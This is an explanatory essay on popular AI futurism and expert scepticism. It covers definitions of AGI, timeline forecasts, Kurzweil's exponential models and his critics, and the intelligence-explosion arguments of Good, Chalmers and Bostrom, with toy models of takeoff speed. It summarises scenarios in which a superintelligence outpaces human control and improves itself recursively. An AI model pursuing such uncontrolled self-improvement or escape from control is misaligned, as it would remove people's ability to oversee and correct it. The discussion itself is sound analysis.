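# Popular AI futurism and expert scepticism about superintelligence and the pace of AI progress

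## What the dispute is about

Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists and popular authors have argued over whether machines will match and then exceed human intelligence. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, considered the possibility in a 1950 paper. The futurists in this dispute believe that such machines are coming and will transform the world; some look forward to them and others dread them. Sceptics doubt that the machines are near, that anyone can build them, or that they deserve the attention, and a sceptic may hold only one of these doubts.

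*AI futures*, a short book review by Devdatt Dubhashi (2021) in the October issue of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives a fair picture of the two sides. It compares three popular books: *Life 3.0* by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, *Android Dreams* by Toby Walsh, and *Artificial Intelligence* by Melanie Mitchell. Walsh and Mitchell are computer scientists who have spent much of their careers in AI. All three authors think machines more intelligent than people are possible in principle, since Tegmark finds no physical law that rules them out and Walsh and Mitchell find no principle of computation that does. All three also fear autonomous weapons and expect automation to threaten jobs.

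Walsh and Mitchell think superintelligent machines are at least several decades away, while Tegmark, as Dubhashi reads him, suggests that they will arrive very soon and that a sizeable number of AI researchers agree. The three also disagree about what to worry about. Tegmark has called AI a more imminent existential threat than climate change, meaning a threat of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Walsh and Mitchell worry about people handing over decisions to stupid machines, by which they mean programs with bugs and biases.

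Dubhashi sides with the computer scientists and thinks Tegmark's comparison with climate change is close to irresponsible, though he notes that a successor to the Go program AlphaGo mastered chess within a year of Walsh doubting that this could easily be done. His review says that Walsh and Mitchell think superintelligence is possible in principle, but then adds that they give reasons why it may never be possible. He presumably means possible in practice, but the slip is common, and much of the wider argument depends on the same ambiguity.

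### Terms that shift

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive.

Many short timelines rest on scaling, which means improving AI with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while keeping the methods broadly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose prose was largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, describes performance as following a power law. Each doubling of an input such as computing power yields roughly the same fractional improvement. Developers have increased the computing power behind their leading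 models four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The curve does not show at what point, if any, a model becomes generally intelligent.

That is partly because people use the term AGI to mean different things. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A common definition in surveys is machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. One research group scored models on ten domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence, and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57 percent. According to a leaked agreement cited in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit.

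People also confuse how general a system is with how clever it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Early language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task. For that reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago, "when we started to have language". Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term early, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first.

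The confusion became a practical matter in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Two people could therefore agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wants people to talk less about AGI and superintelligence and to describe the concrete milestones they expect.

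In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), recounts that AI has also found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software this year. In December 2025 one leading model could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. The length of task that the best systems complete at that success rate has doubled about every three to four months since 2024, or grown eight- to sixteenfold a year. AI systems do less well at messy real-world work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real café and shop where AI managers must cope with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and counts the gap between clean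 and messy tasks among the biggest open questions in forecasting.

### Four questions under two labels

The labels "futurist" and "sceptic" cover positions on at least four separate questions: whether machines can surpass people, how soon they might, how fast society would then change, and whether the result would be good.

The best-known authors disagree least about whether machines could surpass people. Tegmark, Walsh and Mitchell all accept that they could. So does Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, whom newspapers often quote as a sceptic. LeCun argues that today's kind of language model can never reach human-level intelligence, because it has no model of the world, is not grounded in the senses and cannot plan. He has proposed a different design that he thinks could reach it. His doubt about language models is easy to mistake for doubt about machines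 in general.

Predictions about timing vary widely. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best known of the optimists, predicted that in 2029 AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person. He set the "singularity", his name for the merging of human and machine intelligence, at 2045. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he kept both dates and said that most people now expected AI to pass the test sooner than he did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. LeCun's estimate in 2024 was "several years if not a decade", with a real chance of much longer, but even that would have been a bold forecast not long before.

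Mitchell belongs at the distant end, judging by her book. Her more recent statements concern AI's abilities and how to measure them, rather than dates. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she had been surprised by how fast the field had taken off, and that language models still lack the "world models" a mind needs to cope with novelty. By August she was arguing, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" and that researchers have no adequate way to measure it. She wants to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. If she is right, a high test score is weaker evidence of a humanlike ability than it appears, whatever date one favours.

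Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, counts as a sceptic mostly for his view of what happens after advanced AI arrives. He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". According to the notice for one of his talks, the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he expects the effects of advanced AI to unfold slowly even if they prove transformative, and he distinguishes between the invention of methods, the building of applications and their adoption. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. On their account, a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 could both be right. Factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide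 gains in productivity. Software can spread much faster than wiring, so this precedent is limited evidence for Narayanan's view, but it does show that an early date for AGI doesn't determine when its wider effects will follow.

The question that draws the most attention is whether the outcome would be good. Kurzweil thinks it would be, and BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* presents him as ready to defy ageing and merge with AI by 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expects people to build a superintelligence too quickly to control it, and thinks it will not need them. That summary comes from Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who have no sympathy for him, but it agrees with the scenario for which Sarma and colleagues cite him, in which one project's AI rapidly outpaces the rest of the world. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both think that superintelligence is possible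 and likely, and that its effects would be enormous. Although accounts of the subject usually present them as opposites, their views are closer to each other than to Narayanan's on everything except whether the outcome would be good.

Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, reject the questions themselves. They argue that AGI is a vague term used to promise endless abundance while helping executives escape accountability for the money they take in. When someone speaks of the promise or threat of AGI, they would ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to hide. The statements of September 2026 support their complaint that the term is vague. Their description of chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words, has become less convincing, because predicting words well enough turned out to involve much more. A claim can serve someone's interests and still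 be true, so their question can supplement the other four but cannot replace them.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) map the dispute more formally. They leave aside whether AGI would be good or bad and ask only whether it will transform society. "Transformationalists", both hopeful and terrified, think it will. The "skeptics", a looser group, doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, which differ in how much uncertainty their members admit.

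Strong transformationalists believe the change is inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued this in 1983, and a decade later he gave three reasons: technical progress keeps accelerating, machines will eventually improve themselves, and nobody will give up the advantage of getting there first. Fisher and Severini put Kurzweil in this group, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Weak transformationalists think the change is probable. Fisher and Severini's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made his forecast conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving technically feasible.

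Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the exponential curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that growth which looks exponential is usually the middle of an S-curve and will level off. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. Fisher and Severini cite as examples the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. They consider the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, who denied on principle that a machine could have a mind like ours, the earliest strong skeptics.

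Under the whole quarrel Fisher and Severini find three questions:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people tell if they had built it?
- Over what span of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will technological growth be exponential, or will it hold steady or stagnate?

They turn the last of these into a simple model, in which the outcome depends on whether new ideas multiply faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up. They argue that none of the three questions can be settled by scientific proof. A transformationalist has to answer each one favourably, and a strong transformationalist has to be certain of each answer, so the heavier burden of argument falls on that side.

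This argument is persuasive against the strong form but bears less on the forecasts that now matter most. Someone who expects AGI within a few years can point to recent measurements, such as the growing length of tasks that AI completes, without relying on a law of history that holds for centuries. Sarma and colleagues also treat much of the disagreement as open to evidence. They ask whether scaling will suffice for AGI, how quickly society would absorb it, and how fast AI would keep improving after reaching human level, and they list observations that should change minds on each question. They concede, though, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, which Fisher and Severini would have predicted.

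### Experts on both sides

In 2007 it was reasonable to describe the dispute as one between popular authors and experts. Ben Goertzel, a believer in AGI, wrote that year that the "vast majority" of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. That description is no longer accurate, because many leading researchers are now on the futurist side. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to start the AI boom of the 2010s, left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction the same month. He was then the most cited researcher in computer science and had already won the Turing Award, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Amodei co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws before he ran a company.

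The opposite shorthand, "the experts warn", is also inaccurate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, presented the 2023 statement as a warning from the scientists who had built the technology. Fisher and Severini object that he overlooked deep divisions among them. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that many researchers dismissed company heads' forecasts as marketing spin. That criticism applies better to Altman and Amodei, who have products to sell, than to Hinton, who had resigned. Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Mitchell complained to Riley that some of the most famous people in the field were wrong and that politicians believed them. Asked whether she meant Hinton, she replied that many people were calling AI systems sentient and scheming.

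The sceptics have also changed their position. Williams, who counts himself, Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among them, accepts that AI is improving rapidly and thinks machines could in principle reproduce any human ability. He doubts that AI will take over most AI research within a few years, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change beyond recognition soon after. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the futurists are wrong about the speed and scale of change, and he concedes that they are right about its direction.

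## The optimists' case that technology grows exponentially

The best-known argument for rapid progress rests on the falling price of computing. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early version in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He compared the human retina with computer programs that do similar work on images, then scaled up the result to estimate that a machine would need about 10 trillion calculations per second to match the whole brain. Computing had been getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. If that continued, he thought, a supercomputer would reach that speed by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

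Ray Kurzweil built a theory of history on this kind of extrapolation. In his 1999 bestseller *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that computers would have emotions and demand civil rights. According to the 2001 article *Kurzweil's law*, the book revived a debate about machine intelligence that had languished for years.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

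Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. His date for human-level AI, 2029, is a few years later, which leaves some time to develop the software. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled that several hundred experts met at Stanford in 2000 to discuss the prediction. He said about 80 percent agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but they expected it to take a century.

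The brain estimate is very uncertain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a machine that does what the brain does, but 10¹⁹ for one that simulates every neuron in detail. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. This tolerance for error is a strength of the method, but it also means that the hardware figures are too imprecise to support a date of 2029 over 2039.

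Kurzweil derived his 2045 date for the singularity from projected spending on computing as well as its price. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. A year's purchases would then provide 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity of ten billion human brains. He declined to call this the singularity because it would only equal human thought. By the mid-2040s, he expected, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. The arithmetic is correct, but he chose the billionfold threshold, and a smaller multiple would have given an earlier date. The book's appendix also gives a later date, about 2049, for when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.

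Earlier writers had used "singularity" for the arrival of machine superintelligence. Kurzweil uses it more vaguely, for a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life, and *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticises this vagueness. His measure of the singularity has also changed. By 2025 he was describing a millionfold expansion of human intelligence in 2045. In January 2026, in an interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that the next ten years would bring "my definition of singularity", with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. He still gives the 2045 date, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

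### A small model of accelerating growth

Kurzweil explains the curve by feedback, in which engineers use each generation of tools to make the next. In the 2001 essay he models this with two main quantities, computing power per unit of cost (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W). He assumes that V rises in proportion to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help people design their successors. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, where dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows and k is a constant. The more people know, the faster they learn, so knowledge doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth.

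Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, to his model to explain why the doubling time had shrunk from three years to one. Spending also grows exponentially, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to N × V. If spending doubles every ten years, the doubling time of knowledge halves every ten years. Mathematicians call this double exponential growth, because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

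The general formula that Kurzweil printed in 2001 is weaker than this, since its exponent grows only with the square of time. His assumptions do yield the stronger result, however, and so does the curve he fitted to the data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In the 2005 book, he also considered what happens if existing knowledge does more to speed up new discoveries. The table compares his cases with a weaker one, in which each discovery makes the next one harder.

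| Speed at which knowledge grows | Result |
|---|---|
| k × √W | Growth with the square of time |
| k × W | Exponential growth |
| k × W × log W | Double exponential growth |
| k × N × W, with N growing exponentially | Double exponential growth |
| k × W² | Infinite knowledge at a finite date |

Kurzweil rejected the last case, a mathematical singularity, because finite matter and energy could hardly support infinite knowledge. He thought the data matched double exponential growth.

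Kurzweil's 2001 formula has since become less accurate. In his March 2025 talk, he said computing per dollar had increased 75 quadrillion-fold (7.5 × 10¹⁶) since 1939. The formula gives about 10¹⁸ for the same period. An error of four doublings in sixty is small for a forecast made a quarter of a century ahead, but it suggests that the doubling time has stopped shrinking. Kurzweil himself now speaks of a "smooth, exponential trend".

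### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil claims that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Using each decade's starting rate gives 10,230 years, and a smooth curve gives about 14,800. Kurzweil evidently used final rates, since they also reproduce his claim of a century's progress in the first 25 years and the 20 years of progress that Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a set of reissued essays, assigns to the whole twentieth century.

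If the rate of progress doubles every decade, each decade brings as much progress as all of history before it. Kurzweil made the same claim in another form when he forecast, also in January 2026, that the years 2025 to 2035 would bring as much progress as the preceding century.

Kurzweil measures progress by the pace of "paradigm shifts", changes of approach such as the wheel, the printing press and the World Wide Web. The problem is that there is no agreed list of these shifts, and people remember recent ones better than old ones, so almost any list will make progress seem to speed up towards the present.

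Income is easier to measure. By Kurzweil's own inflation-adjusted figure, Americans earn ten times as much as they did a century ago, which means incomes have doubled about every thirty years. If they kept growing at that pace, the twenty-first century would bring about 390 years of gains at the rate at which it began, a fiftieth of what he claims. Computing power per dollar has grown roughly as he expected, but nothing in the model explains why progress in general, which unlike computing power has no clear unit, should keep pace with it.

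### S-curves and the complexity brake

Kurzweil agrees with Theodore Modis that growth in any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But he argues that computing has passed through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. As each approached its limit, investment shifted to a successor. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s until they could not make them any smaller and keep the vacuum, and by then transistors were already being sold in portable radios. Kurzweil therefore sees the long exponential as a series of S-curves. He expects physical limits to end this growth eventually, but thinks they are far off because he calculates that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations per second.

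Four successful transitions between technologies in one industry give the theory some support, but they don't establish a law. Kurzweil expected the fifth technology, the integrated circuit, to reach its limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace it. The computing trend he presented in 2025 still ended with an integrated circuit, an Nvidia chip. Engineers had improved integrated circuits more than he predicted, so the trend continued without the switch to a new technology that he said would sustain it.

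The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a gloomier objection to Kurzweil's picture of steady progress. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he sees instead "a few fragile and improbable victories", and he fears that human stupidity could yet reverse them. A curve fitted to past progress cannot rule out such a reversal, because the data come only from a civilisation that survived.

The most famous exchange took place in 2011, when Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science,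 but they expected science to slow down. They argued that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance makes the remaining task look larger. They called this the "complexity brake" in a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprinted.

In Kurzweil's model, if discoveries become hard enough as knowledge accumulates, knowledge moves from the second row of the table to the first, where growth is no longer exponential. Exponentially rising spending could restore exponential growth, but only for as long as the spending kept rising. The dispute therefore depends on how much harder discoveries become as knowledge accumulates, which could in principle be measured.

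Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read his book and had cited only the 2001 essay. That essay already includes an answer to Allen's complexity brake. The human genome contains about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and Kurzweil estimates that the initial design of the brain fits into about 100 million, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. Much of the brain repeats the same patterns, so scientists need not work out each connection separately.

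This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the brain is infinitely complex. It is weaker against Allen and Greaves, because a short design can still be very hard to understand. Kurzweil himself says that a brain's complexity increases more than ten-million-fold as it interacts with the world.

Meanwhile, Lincoln Cannon attacked a different premise in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He pointed out that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scanning, which AI has not relied on so far, but his general point has held up better than anything else in the exchange.

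### From computing power to working methods

Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier accused him of relying on a software "deus ex machina", a solution that arrives from nowhere. In the 2005 book Kurzweil answered with examples of software that had improved quickly. Between 1945 and 1985, better algorithms had cut the number of operations needed for one standard problem in physics by a factor of 300,000, before any gain from hardware. But he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years. He expected intelligent software to come mainly from copying the brain, which robots the size of blood cells would scan from inside its capillaries by around 2030.

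In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto used two graphics chips to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. The network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Since then, scaling up such networks has given them abilities that nobody programmed in. Neural networks were partly inspired by the brain, but their designers did not have to understand it first, so Allen and Greaves had put too much weight on neuroscience. Kurzweil had too, but his broader prediction, that cheap computing would lead to methods able to use it, has held up very well.

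Much of the recent growth in AI computing power comes from higher spending. Kurzweil's figure for the gain since 1939 implies that computing per dollar has doubled about every eighteen months on average, or grown by a factor of 1.6 a year. If prices kept falling at that pace, they explain only part of the four- to sixfold yearly growth in the computing power behind leading models. Developers must have supplied the rest, a further factor of two and a half to four every year, by buying more chips and running them for longer. This spending, the N term in Kurzweil's model, can grow faster than the economy for a while but not for decades. The pace of the past fifteen years is therefore weaker evidence for a permanent law of technology than it first appears, though that pace may last long enough to matter.

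### What the optimists promise

Kurzweil expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2032, the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for each year that passes. He says a diligent person now gains about four months per year. Hopewell (2026) recounts in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* that Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gave the date as around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people".

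Kurzweil's reason is that biology is becoming a branch of computing. In his Science Friday interview, he contrasted the roughly 170,000 protein structures people had worked out with the 200 million the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted in 2022. At an MIT talk covered in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he predicted that simulated "digital trials" will replace medical trials on people.

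Knowing a protein's shape is not enough to predict what a drug will do to a patient over twenty years. Ynetnews reports gerontologists' objection that the great gains in life expectancy in the twentieth century came largely from vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and fewer infant deaths, and that it has since risen more slowly in the longest-lived countries. Adding years at the end of life is much harder than preventing early death. Even sympathetic researchers are more cautious than Kurzweil. Hopewell cites Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for longer life, who gives about even odds by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church, who has suggested 2050.

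Dario Amodei makes a more careful version of the promise in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagines millions of copies of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They might make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, prevent or cure most infectious disease and cancer, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also hopes for better treatment of mental illness and fast economic growth in poor countries.

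Amodei proposes an acceleration of about tenfold. He does not expect more because cells and animals grow at their own speed, experiments depend on one another, data may be missing, and laws and habits slow people down. His argument is better than Kurzweil's, which extends a curve, because he considers where extra intelligence would help and what would still limit it, though his figures, like Kurzweil's, are guesses.

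Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, is closer to Kurzweil's view. Altman wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He thought life would still feel fairly normal, because exponential growth looks steep when you look ahead and flat when you look back. Kurzweil had made a similar argument in October 2024, when an interviewer asked whether self-improving AI would bring a sudden explosion. He said no, and predicted fast but exponential growth.

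In 2026 Kurzweil still kept to his date of 2029 for AGI. He said in January that AI would not be convincing that year, but he thought everyone would accept it by 2029. He has not changed his date since 1999, while other people have moved theirs towards it, so he is an exception to the economist John Quiggin's joke in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also kept to his timeline. He told a panel, in a discussion transcribed by A Letter a Day, that he saw an even chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

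Altman's tone has changed more. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). But he also said that governments would need to limit how fast and how far AI may improve itself, which he found hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

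## The case for an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil expects AI to keep improving along a smooth exponential curve. Other futurists expect a sharp break, because a machine that can do AI research could help build its own successor. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces this idea to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1962) suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

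Good's best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper imagines a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good wrongly thought it would probably arrive before 2000, but he also guessed that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", as today's leading systems do.

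Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, added an argument about speed. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such mental simulations at electronic speed would make a similar jump. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Computing has kept getting cheaper, so that did not happen, but his forecast could still fail for other reasons.

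### The argument in steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. In simplified form, it runs:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as they are.
2. Soon afterwards, they or their machines will improve it until it is more intelligent than any person.
3. Each gain in ability makes the next gain at least as easy. A system 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. **This premise carries the weight.**
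4. Nothing prevents people or machines from using this ability, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.
5. Enough of these gains add up to superintelligence.

Therefore superintelligence will follow soon after human-level AI. By "soon" Chalmers means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable too.

For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Programmers can usually improve a working program or learning algorithm, but making a copy of a human brain more accurate doesn't turn it into a genius.

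Chalmers calls the argument's key premise the "proportionality thesis". Suppose superintelligence means a hundred times human ability. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, the 49th improvement passes that mark. If the gains instead shrink from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, ability never rises more than about 21 percent above where it started. Good's paragraph does not distinguish these cases, because it shows only that a better designer could produce a better machine, not how much better.

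Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argues that the difference in their ability is fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing built on other people's mathematics, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the difference in their ability. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious technical obstacle. He thinks a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. Vinge thought competition would rule out such restraint.

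A separate argument for an intelligence explosion relies on computing speed. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. If this pattern continues, the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Yudkowsky later dropped the argument, which assumes that designers spend all their time thinking and never wait for manufacturing.

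### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asks how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, whenever it begins. Bostrom writes the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of skilled work yields little improvement. The equation is true more or less by definition, and Bostrom calls it merely qualitative until someone decides how to measure its parts. It is useful for separating the question of whether the effort will grow from the question of whether the work will get harder.

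The effort to improve an AI comes from the AI itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. At first, people do nearly all the work. Bostrom calls the point at which the AI contributes more than everyone else the "crossover". After that, any increase in the AI's ability also increases the effort that goes into improving it.

Bostrom distinguished three speeds of "takeoff", AI's rise from human level to an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for people to try policies, negotiate treaties and train new experts. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people can use existing institutions but hardly have time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so people can rely only on what they prepared beforehand. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

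One of Bostrom's reasons was that a new human-level AI might find unused resources, which he called an "overhang". It might read the whole Library of Congress within weeks, or spread onto thousands of cheap computers. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* include the good objection that developers would probably have used these resources already, on the way to human level. This happened with text, since developers trained language models on much of the internet when the models could still barely write coherently. Bostrom also allowed that the first human-level AI might need expensive supercomputers that nobody could cheaply multiply, which looks right given the leading developers' computing bills. Part of the hardware overhang remains, since chips bought to train a model can later run many copies of it.

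Bostrom's other reason is feedback. In his example, outside researchers supply constant effort, and the AI's ability at first doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, when the AI begins to contribute as much to its own improvement as they do, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

For this to happen, an AI's recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve, must halve each time its ability doubles. Bostrom infers this from the historical pace of progress in computing and software, assuming that the effort behind it was roughly constant. But developers have sharply increased their spending, so the past growth of AI does not show that improvement was getting easier. Bostrom describes the example as a possible path, and its assumption about recalcitrance is generous.

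### A toy model

A single equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here I is the AI's ability, dI/dt is the rate at which it grows, c sets the initial pace, and r measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Several rows of Kurzweil's table have the same form, with the world's knowledge in place of the machine's ability. In Bostrom's terms, if the AI does all the work, r = 1 means constant recalcitrance. Improvement gets harder as ability grows if r is lower than 1, and easier if it is higher.

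Suppose that ability starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

With r = 0.5, each doubling of ability takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes about 17 months. With r = 1.5, each takes about 29 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. The proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that r is at least 1.

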